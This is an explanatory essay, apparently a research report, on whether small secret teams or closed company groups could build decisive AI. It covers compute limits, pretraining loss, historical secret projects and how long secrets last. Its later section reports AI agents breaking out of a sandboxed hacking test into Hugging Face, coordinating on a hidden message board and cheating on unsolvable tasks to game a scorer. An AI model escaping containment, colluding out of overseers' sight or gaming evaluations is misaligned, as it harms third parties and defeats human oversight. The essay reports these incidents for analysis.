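Their test used fairly easy questions, mostly multiple choice, and other evidence suggests larger gains at small scale. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on an online forum, credits Muon, a recent improvement in how training adjusts a model's numbers, with about a twofold gain by itself. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed standard on eight H100s, the time has fallen from 45 minutes to under three. Amateurs with a few chips can clearly make useful discoveries, but they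 cannot afford to check whether those discoveries still work at 10²⁶ FLOP.

Running a model is much cheaper than training it. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models able to run on a single gaming GPU matched the best models overall from 6 to 12 months earlier. However, developers with data centres usually trained those smaller models, or the larger models whose answers they learned from. A small team can therefore run a model about as good as last year's best on its own hardware, but to surpass this year's best it has to add something that the large developers lack.

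### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

The measurements so far mostly describe published methods, while a closed group would have private ones. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI allowed an unusual look at its own progress when Pachocki (2026) released the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the piece of text that actually comes next. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the same measurement on another scale. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely continuations.

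Two days later the nonprofit evaluator METR published an analysis of the record, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's codebase. The paper fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of the training run, would suggest a slowdown.

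One explanation is that AI has begun to speed up the research. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a more ordinary one. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In about March 2026 it solved the problem, applied two years of human research at once, and then used the larger clusters it had acquired meanwhile. The dates fit this account well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so the steep stretch follows an unusually flat one. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that the test set is small.

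The flat stretch also shows that loss can fail to reflect large improvements. OpenAI's models improved enormously between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost entirely through post-training. Kaplan (2026) responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and also stressed that loss leaves out the gains from post-training.

According to gw, the acceleration gives a basement team very little, because the gains came from a backlog inside one company and from more chips. If better methods caused the acceleration instead, the team would first have to obtain them. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) warns that discoveries a company makes but does not use can leak or be stolen, and would then speed up other developers. A rival company or a government would benefit from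 nearly all of these discoveries, while a thief with fifty chips would benefit only from those that work at that scale.

Larsen and his co-authors also think it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. This would help a small team more than any fall in loss, because the team could start from a model with public weights and skip pretraining, the most expensive stage. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending only about $294,000 on the post-training that turned its base model into R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. Post-training at the leading companies has since become much more expensive, so a cheap version would again need an idea that those companies had missed.

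### The experiments before the final run

The basement calculation assumed that the team would spend its whole year on one training run and that the run would work the first time. Developers usually train many smaller models first to find out which ideas are worth using, and some large runs fail. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments and unreleased models. It has since done the same analysis for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai by matching their reported spending to the models they released about three months later.

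If a basement team also needed nine-tenths of its computing for experiments, it would have about 10²³ FLOP a year left for the final training run, less than was used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A very long run could not make up for this. Redwood Research notes that companies favour shorter runs when algorithms improve quickly, because a long run cannot use improvements that appear after it starts.

### Whether computing power limits AI researchers

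Experiments matter even more if AI systems do the research. A company can make any number of copies of an AI researcher, but their experiments may all be limited by the same supply of chips. Economists ask whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading laboratories from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour and compute can easily replace each other. When they assumed instead that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, the same data implied that each is of little use without the other. The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments are informative, which is also what a small secret team most needs to know.

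Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, analyses the dispute using *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If *r* is 1.2, doubling research effort yields 1.2 doublings of efficiency. These gains supply more AI research effort, so progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips. If *r* is below 1, each round yields less than the last and progress fizzles out.

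Past data may make *r* look too high, because compute grew while the methods were being improved. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen about 3.3-fold. But if the company uses the new methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the old methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson expects the bias to be small because he thinks companies compare methods every few months, too often for compute to grow much in between.

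His conclusion is reassuring only for a group that already has a large cluster. A closed group within a company could keep its compute fixed at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP per run and still benefit from methods that work at that scale. A small team without such a cluster would have to achieve its *r* at a smaller scale, where Gundlach and colleagues' evidence suggests that progress has been much slower.

### Few people, many workers

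Small teams used to be unable to get much done. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, now let them do more. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone have more than doubled what Anthropic's individual researchers achieve.

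Code is only part of research, and the other evidence is weak. METR (2026) cites self-reported productivity gains of about fourfold at Anthropic and twofold in its own survey, but warns that both need great caution. Few good tests measure how well agents improve training methods, and most of those lack a human score for comparison or stop at 8 or 40 hours of human work. Companies have better evidence internally. Anthropic let evaluators see it for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of what they had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers.

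A fourfold gain makes ten people as productive as forty, which is still the size of a small laboratory. Agents that need no supervision would bring a larger change, because the amount of labour available would then depend on the number of chips. Colossus 2 can run about 22,000 times as many agents as a basement with fifty chips, however many agents one chip can run. A basement team could rent agents from a large developer, but that developer would have a record of their work and could switch the agents off. A closed group does not have this problem. Twenty people with a tenth of Colossus 2 would control the equivalent of 111,000 H100s and would not need to hire anyone.

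### Three attempts to do more with less

Safe Superintelligence is the real company closest to the picture of a small team building AI in a basement. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two others in June 2024 to build superintelligence and sell nothing until then. In September 2024, Reuters reported that it had raised $1 billion and had ten employees. Sutskever put the total at $3 billion in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. That is about a thousand times what the basement project in the calculation above would need. He argued that research needs some computing power but not the most, since the experiments behind the original transformer used no more than 64 chips from 2017, though he said more computing power helps in building the very best system. The company keeps its methods secret, but people in the field know that it exists and who works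 there.

DeepSeek became the standard example of a small team producing an unexpectedly strong model. In December 2024 it released V3, a model close to the American frontier, and reported that the final training run had used 2,048 chips for about two months and cost $5.6 million. R1 followed in January 2025, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Many people took the $5.6 million for the cost of the whole project, although DeepSeek's report said it excluded earlier research and experiments. The run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take the fifty-chip basement five years, and the report listed around 200 contributors. DeepSeek had published its earlier models and methods rather than hiding them, but investors had not paid attention.

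If Byrnes is right, the search for the brain's "core algorithm" would matter most. Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory that started in January 2026 with $180 million, is looking for ways to train AI on far less data, and its founders point to the brain as evidence that this is possible. It announced its launch to the press on its first day. Byrnes is more worried about researchers who experiment with toy models and post their papers and code online. If the method comes from them, most of it will be public before anyone builds a powerful system with it. A small secret team would then need to hide only the last few weeks of work, but it would be competing with everyone else who had read the same papers.

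## Historical cases of large and small secret projects

A team that can afford to build a decisive AI system must also keep the project secret until the system is ready. Four twentieth-century projects show how long groups of very different sizes have kept their work secret, though a government backed each one.

### Four secret projects

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was so large that officials could hide little except its purpose. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used the project's records to count 125,310 employees at the peak in 1944. Workers kept leaving and being replaced, so he estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on it at some point before August 1945. The project cost about $2 billion, a little under 1 percent of American war spending. Los Alamos, where scientists designed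 the bomb, had a couple of thousand employees at most.

Biopreparat was a Soviet agency of 30,000 to 40,000 people that developed biological weapons under the cover of a civilian drug industry. The government founded it in 1974, two years after signing the treaty that bans such weapons. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people, and the authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected a weapons accident, but they did not learn how big the Soviet programme was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described something ten times larger than they had suspected. Western governments told the public little until 1992, when the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme existed and ordered it to stop.

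British code-breakers at Bletchley Park read German military messages throughout the Second World War. By early 1945, about 9,000 people worked there and at its outstations, and most handled only one small part of the process. Many never told even their spouses about the work. The British public learned of it in 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published a book with the government's reluctant permission.

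The only small case comes from the intelligence agency GCHQ, Bletchley's successor. In 1970 James Ellis, a GCHQ engineer, proposed that two people could exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. This is public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic. GCHQ kept the work secret until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. American academics had published the same two methods in 1976 and 1977 and received the credit.

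| | Manhattan Project | Biopreparat | Bletchley Park | Cryptography at GCHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 125,310 at peak | 30,000–40,000 | About 9,000 at peak | Three inventors and some colleagues |
| Money | About $2 billion | No agreed figure | No agreed figure | A few salaries |
| Years hidden from the public | 3 (1942–45) | 18 (1974–92) | 35 (1939–74) | 27 (1970–97) |
| Who knew | Top officials, senior scientists, a few legislators | Soviet leaders, officers, senior scientists | Churchill, a few ministers and commanders, senior staff | Some staff at GCHQ and its American counterpart |
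| Who found out | Soviet intelligence, from 1941 | Britain and the United States, from a defector in 1989 | Soviet intelligence, during the war | No known spy; academics reinvented it |
| How it ended | The United States used the bomb and announced it | Yeltsin admitted it | A former officer's book | GCHQ disclosed it |

The size of these projects explains little about how long they stayed secret. Nine thousand people kept one secret for 35 years, while the much larger Manhattan Project became public after three years only because the government dropped the bomb. A government announced or permitted the disclosure in every case except Biopreparat, where defectors forced it, and no insider ended the secrecy of any project by going to the press.

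The projects also had different things to hide. The army could not hide the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford, so it hid their purpose. Biopreparat's plants could make ordinary medicines, so an outsider might see nothing wrong with them. GCHQ had only a few pages of mathematics to protect and protected them very well, but outsiders still caught up with Cocks in four years and with Williamson in two. A small team with a new AI method would face the same difficulty, because secrecy would not stop others from having the same idea.

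### Congress, Truman and Stalin

At first, officials paid for the atomic bomb with money that Congress had approved for other purposes, such as the Army Corps of Engineers, but by 1944 this was no longer enough. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, describes how congressional leaders hid $800 million in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight legislators knew what the money was for. When House Speaker Sam Rayburn caught one of them talking to a reporter, he told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter never did.

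The rest of Congress knew something about the project. The under secretary of war, Patterson (1945), wrote in a memo that he and General Marshall had mentioned it to a House subcommittee in general terms, in closed sessions and off the record. He added that members had heard a good deal about it from their constituents, as might be expected when it employed so many people. Members had rumours but nothing they could easily act on. Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican, liked to inspect military sites for waste, but the army would not let him into Oak Ridge. He had to keep asking until the president approved a visit.

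Harry Truman came closer than most people to uncovering the Manhattan Project. In June 1943 a Senate committee he chaired began asking about land purchases for the Hanford plant, according to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, asked him to leave the site alone, and Truman agreed. He still did not know that the project existed when President Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945 and he became president. Stimson and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, gave him his first full briefing on 25 April, 103 days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* identifies the memo they brought as Groves's "Atomic Fission Bombs".

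Soviet intelligence learned of plans for an atomic bomb more than three years before Truman did. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* recounts that it first heard of the British and American plans in September 1941, probably from John Cairncross, the private secretary of a British minister. In April 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, wrote to Stalin that British and American papers on nuclear fission had suddenly stopped appearing. Later, Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass all passed on secrets from Los Alamos at the same time without knowing about one another. Stalin already knew about the bomb when Truman told him in July 1945 that he had a new weapon of unusual force.

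The Department of Energy estimates that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The first Soviet test came 49 months after the first American one, so spying cut the American lead by roughly a fifth to a quarter. Spying could not save the Soviet Union more time because it still had to build its own uranium and plutonium factories, whereas someone who stole a finished AI model would need only enough chips to run it.

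### Who gets past the secrecy

The bomb project suggests a pattern in which a project stays secret from the public and most legislators but not from a foreign intelligence service. Bletchley Park fits this pattern well. Cairncross moved there in 1942 and gave the Soviet Union decoded German messages, three decades before British voters learned that anyone had decoded them. Biopreparat fits less well. Foreign governments learned about it before the public did, but only after 15 years, and only because a senior scientist came to them. GCHQ does not fit. It employed a Soviet spy, Geoffrey Prime, in those years, but there is no public sign that he passed on the new cryptography.

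The Manhattan Project kept its secret from Germany and Japan, the enemies its leaders feared most. Physicists in both countries heard rumours, but no German or Japanese spy got inside. The Soviet Union succeeded because many Americans and Britons sympathised with communism, and most of its sources volunteered. An intelligence service looks for such people and needs only one. Legislators mostly waited for officials to tell them about the project, and Senator Truman dropped his inquiry when Secretary of War Stimson asked him to. This difference is the main reason to expect that foreign spies would also learn about a secret AI programme before most legislators did, especially if the programme were large and gave spies more people to recruit.

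### Grimes's model of how long secrets last

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to turn the common belief that "someone would have talked" into a formula. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that each of *N* people has the same small chance *p* of giving the secret away in a year, whether on purpose or by accident, and that a single leak ends it. The chance that at least one person leaks in a given year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. He treats this as a constant rate, so the probability that the secret is out after *t* years is

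*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*]).

To estimate *p*, the chance that any one member leaks in a given year, Grimes took three scandals and assumed that each had a 50 percent chance of exposure by the time it came out. The National Security Agency (NSA) ran its internet surveillance programme PRISM for about six years before Edward Snowden revealed it. Dividing the risk among the agency's 30,000 staff gives about 4 leaks per million people per year. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, gives nearly the same rate. Misleading forensic work at the FBI, with about 500 staff, gives 245 per million, roughly 60 times as much. Grimes used the lowest rate, to favour the conspirators. At that rate, a group that wants to keep the risk of exposure below 5 percent for five years can have at most about 2,500 members, compared with 42 at the FBI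 rate.

The model gives the following chances of exposure for the four historical projects and a hypothetical AI team, assuming each stays the same size and everyone on its payroll knows the secret.

| Project | People | Years | Lowest leak rate | Highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,310 | 3 | 70% | 95% |
| Biopreparat | 35,000 | 18 | 91% | Almost 100% |
| Bletchley Park | 9,000 | 35 | 72% | Almost 100% |
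| Cryptography at GCHQ | 10 (a guess) | 27 | 0.1% | 6% |
| Small AI team | 10 | 2 | 0.01% | 0.5% |

Even at the lowest rate, the chance that all three large secrets would last as long as they did is under 1 percent. This counts against the model, but people remember these projects partly because their secrets lasted so long. The headcounts are also far too high, because they include workers such as bricklayers at Hanford, who could reveal only that the army was building something big.

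The published criticism centers on this second problem. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, points out that the figure for PRISM counts everyone at the NSA, including janitors, when the number who knew might be in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, the leak rate would be a hundred times higher. He also objects that Grimes had only three cases, all of them American institutions, and no groups of 10 or 20 people. The bottom rows of the table, which matter most for a basement project, are therefore extrapolated.

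Grimes also made a mathematical mistake. For groups that shrink as members die, his curves showed the probability of exposure rising and then falling, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, the forum user nmrqip (2016) compared this to dead patients coming back to life. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk year by year. The results for groups of constant size did not change. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used the corrected formula, but with the same leak rate from the same three scandals.

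The philosopher Hagen (2022) makes two deeper objections in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*. The first is that Grimes took his leak rate only from secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that never did. The second is that a leak often fails to expose the secret. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, described the NSA's access to the company's data, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, raised similar alarms. Little happened until Snowden produced documents. The Manhattan Project supports Hagen's second objection. Its security staff handled more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorised people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South even preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235. Investigators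 traced the sermons to a Bible college's pamphlet, and the project stayed secret.

Hagen also notes that many plots need only temporary secrecy. This applies to AI more than to most of the conspiracy theories Grimes considered. Someone who faked a Moon landing would have to keep quiet forever, but an AI team may need secrecy for only a year. In the model, about 13,000 people could keep a secret for one year with a 5 percent risk of exposure at the lowest leak rate, and about 215 could at the highest.

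### The arithmetic of silence

People who see something plainly wrong may be much more likely to speak up than Grimes's rates imply. Suppose, for illustration, that each member of a team would independently report serious wrongdoing with a probability of 20 percent. The chance that all *n* members stay silent is then 0.8^*n*, which is 33 percent for a team of 5, about 11 percent for a team of 10, about 1 percent for a team of 20 and about 1 in 70,000 for a team of 50.

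By this estimate, someone who plans to misuse an AI system has a strong reason to keep the group tiny, and replacing human staff with AI agents makes that easier. The result depends heavily on the assumed 20 percent chance that each person would report. If that chance were only 5 percent, a team of 50 would have an 8 percent chance of staying silent.

The assumption that team members decide independently whether to report is the weaker one. The founder of a small secret team picks people he trusts, and they hear the same arguments, hold shares in the same company and eat lunch together. If one of them has doubts but sees that nobody else objects, he may well decide that he has misunderstood something. Suppose that half of all teams are so loyal that nobody would report, and that in the other half each member has a 40 percent chance of reporting. The average person still reports 20 percent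 of the time, but a team of 50 now stays silent half the time, and adding another 50 people makes no difference.

Wartime security relied on this kind of shared motive. According to the official history quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, people kept the bomb secret largely out of patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass, who leaked its secrets separately, also shared a motive, communism. Secrecy probably depends on whether the group includes anyone with other loyalties, which is more likely in a large workforce than among five friends.

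A report also exposes a project only if somebody believes it. If listeners take only half of reports seriously, each member's 20 percent chance of exposing the project falls to 10 percent, and a team of 5 escapes exposure 59 percent of the time. Documents would make reports more believable, as they did for Snowden, and whistleblower laws would help by making it safer to come forward.

A private team would lack some of the means that governments had to keep projects secret. Wartime censors controlled the press, and anyone who talked risked prosecution under the Espionage Act. Staff at Bletchley and GCHQ had signed the Official Secrets Act. An AI company can offer its staff money and threaten them with lawsuits, but it cannot send the Speaker of the House to silence a reporter. The historical record is therefore most informative about secret state programmes and least informative about basement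 projects. Even the GCHQ inventors, whose group was about as small as a basement team, worked inside an agency devoted to secrecy.

### Whether governments would build AI this way

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the United States would start something like a Manhattan Project for AI. He expected the core research team, a few hundred people, to move to a secure location by late 2026, 2027 or 2028. He reasoned that AI able to do any mental work would decide military competition with China, so the government could not leave the secrets of such AI with start-ups. As of December 2026, the leading American developers are still private companies that sell their models to the public.

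Some critics accept nearly all of his premises but reject his conclusion. They point out that every modern army depends on electricity and steel, yet no government launched a Manhattan Project to develop either. A state can buy both on the open market and guard only the last steps, such as the design of a bomber. Nuclear weapons are unusual because governments control almost the entire production chain. If AI is more like electricity, a general-purpose input that each user combines with private data and tools, the armed forces can keep their applications secret and leave the models to companies.

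In 1942 no company had a reason to spend $2 billion on uranium, so the state had to. Wellerstein puts that sum at around $30 billion in 2012 dollars. Private investors have paid a similar amount for the Colossus 2 data centre alone.

Defenders of Aschenbrenner's forecast answer that AI, unlike electricity, has a bottleneck that a government can seize. The largest models need rare chips and huge data centres, much as a bomb needs enriched uranium. They add that an AI that can do research on its own, including weapons research, is close to being a finished weapon, and that anyone who copied the weights would have it too. Both arguments are reasonable, and they become stronger as models need less help from their users. They show why a government would want control of the leading models, but it could also get that control through contracts, security rules or a quiet agreement with one company.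 It might also act too late, after several rivals had bought enough chips to build similar models.

So the critics seem right that a single large secret project is not inevitable. Whether one is needed depends partly on what the secrecy would achieve, and the Manhattan Project offers weak support for secrecy. It hid the bomb from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union, which became America's main rival. Most of Congress also voted to fund the project without knowing what the money was for.

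If AI resembles an ordinary industry, a new Los Alamos is less likely, but a secret state programme is still possible. Biopreparat hid inside an industry with legitimate purposes. A government with friendly AI companies could similarly put a small team with security clearances inside a publicly known data centre, without building a secret city.

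## What AI companies have kept inside, and when outsiders learned of it

A closed group inside a known AI company has to hide only what its strongest model can do and how the group uses it. Several cases from 2026 are dated precisely enough to calculate how long outsiders didn't know about an unreleased model or what it had done.

### The Axios report and the size of the gap

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. None of the models was yet a superintelligence, but in internal tests they had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain. People inside and outside the companies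 were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, or even to stop training new ones.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold models back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills printed, neither spokesperson denied that the gap was large.

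But Mills gives no test scores, names or dates for these models. "Far more powerful" could mean a few months of ordinary progress or much more. All the sources are anonymous, and it is unclear how many had used the models themselves. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter.

The other evidence on how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones is mixed. In July 2026 a mathematician used Claude Fable 5, a model that anyone could pay for, to disprove the decades-old Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. By November the most famous result, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, came from an unreleased model. Two results are too few to show that the gap is widening. Unreleased models are also not always far ahead of public ones. When Anthropic had a team of agents write a computer-checked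 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it used an internal research model that it rated as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

Insiders can also use more computing power. OpenAI's internal model produced about 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) for its proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Willison calculated that this much text would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, so few outsiders could have paid for the attempt even if they had had the model. The unreleased Claude that improved a result related to the Riemann hypothesis in August needed only 31 million tokens, according to Anthropic, and the employee who prompted it was not a mathematician. Those tokens would cost about $1,550 at the $50 per million that the company charged for Fable 5, so outsiders could have afforded that attempt but lacked access to the model.

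### Claude Mythos

The best-documented delay involved Claude Mythos Preview. Early training results suggested to Anthropic that the model would be very capable. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Internal use began on 24 February 2026.

The public learned of the model by accident when Fortune (2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left a draft blog post about it in a data store that anyone could search. According to Quartz, a Cambridge researcher who examined the store for Fortune counted nearly 3,000 files that the company had not published on its site. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up an outside tool, then confirmed that the model existed and that some customers were already trying it.

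On 7 April Anthropic described the model in detail and said it would not make the model generally available, largely because of its ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Selected organisations that maintain important software could use it for defence. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz called it the first model since GPT-2 in 2019 that a developer had initially withheld from the public altogether. That claim can only cover models that developers have announced, since outsiders cannot count the rest.

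Anthropic opened general access on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The public version, Claude Fable 5, passes questions on risky topics to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted, went only to selected partners. Anthropic later suspended access to both, then restored it. The public therefore waited 105 days to use a model of this class for most purposes, and Anthropic deliberately continued to withhold the most dangerous abilities from them.

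The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier, internal versions of the model. The most worrying behaviour emerged only during the weeks of monitored use by staff, after the 24-hour review had found no reason to stop. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had warned of this in January 2025. It argued that developers should test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use and that the public has a right to know what is going on.

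### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In May and June 2026 OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. In July it ran one of them and the commercially available GPT-5.6 Sol through a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Each agent was supposed to work alone on its own task, without internet access, but agents used previously unknown software flaws and login details exposed online to escape the test environment and break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

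Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents found an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks with no solution. OpenAI later found that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, but they kept going because they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had found the answers, and they hoped to learn more about the scorer at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

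Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the attack, and the company disclosed it on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack but did not know which model they ran on. On 17 July OpenAI, writing as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

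OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, but at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced some of those login details after the attack. OpenAI (2026) admitted its part in the attack the following day.

Some people at OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. The first message on the improvised board dates from 12 May, and an internal team saw an agent using it in late May. On 27 June responders traced another alert to agents communicating through the board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its importance.

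The public learned the details in stages. On 21 July OpenAI described the stronger of the two models as "pre-release", which suggested that customers would soon have it. A week later it corrected this, saying the model was an internal prototype that it had never meant to release. Fortune (2026) reported in early August, after a talk by OpenAI executives, that the agents had been exchanging messages since May. The full technical report came out on 26 August, 46 days after the attack on Hugging Face's servers began.

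Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six unpaid days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand complete transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their assignment did not cover the events in May or OpenAI's response, so we rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of who at the company knew what, and when. Hugging Face's post independently confirms the most embarrassing part of the chronology, that the victim went public three days before OpenAI's alert.

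### How long outsiders waited

Outsiders have learned of other unreleased models through mathematical results. Levent Alpöge messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on a Sunday night to ask about announcing his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and published it that Friday, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026). Anthropic has not published the date the model he used was ready. It had mentioned an unreleased research version of Claude on 10 August, but that may have been a different model.

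In the table, "developer knew" means the earliest date on which someone at the company demonstrably knew. The delay runs from the first date in the row to the day the public learned. All dates are in 2026.

| Case | Existed or happened | Developer knew | Public learned | Delay in days | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview exists | In internal use from 24 February | By 24 February | 26 March | 30 | A reporter found files left open by mistake |
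| Public can use a Mythos-class model | In internal use from 24 February | By 24 February | 9 June | 105 | Anthropic released Fable 5 |
| Message board of OpenAI's agents | 12 May | Late May (one team) | 5 August | 85 | OpenAI executives gave a talk |
| OpenAI's internal research model exists | In use by 26 June | By 26 June | 21 July | At least 25 | OpenAI explained the intrusion |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 5; 10 for OpenAI's role | The victim detected it |
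| Claude's improved result on the Riemann zeros | Model's date not public | Not public | 10 August | Unknown | Anthropic announced it |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | Checked by computer on 6 September | 6 September | Later in September | At most 24 for the proof; unknown for the model | OpenAI announced it |
| Riemann proof | Model's date not public | By 15 November | 20 November | At least 5 for the proof; unknown for the model | Alpöge published it |

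The known delays range from five days to three and a half months. The companies disclosed their mathematical successes quickly. Among things that had gone wrong, the message board took the longest to become public, at 85 days, because for most of that time the people who might have disclosed it did not understand what their colleagues had seen.

Every case in the table eventually became public, so the table probably understates how long companies can keep a secret. Hagen raised the same problem with Grimes's leak rates. The table is also far from complete. METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that incidents similar to OpenAI's but less severe have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

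A rival company may hear of a secret project before the public does. OpenAI says it began its Navier–Stokes effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour, which it later realised was about work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said its model had solved the preceding step by totally different means. Whoever is right about the method, news of one company's secret project had reached its main competitor and changed what that competitor worked on.

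### Whether the gap will widen

Patel (2026), the podcaster who interviewed Sutskever, expects the leading companies to stop releasing anything close to the models they use to build the next ones. He bases this prediction, in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, on the companies' incentives.

Releasing a model takes a lot of work that does not advance AI research. A company has to build filters against misuse, design the product, arrange secure access through cloud providers and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model in skills that customers want but AI research does not require, such as making slides. This work slows recursive self-improvement. Patel also expects new releases to become unpopular as they threaten more jobs, and companies may fear that each release will provoke the government, while internal work attracts less attention.

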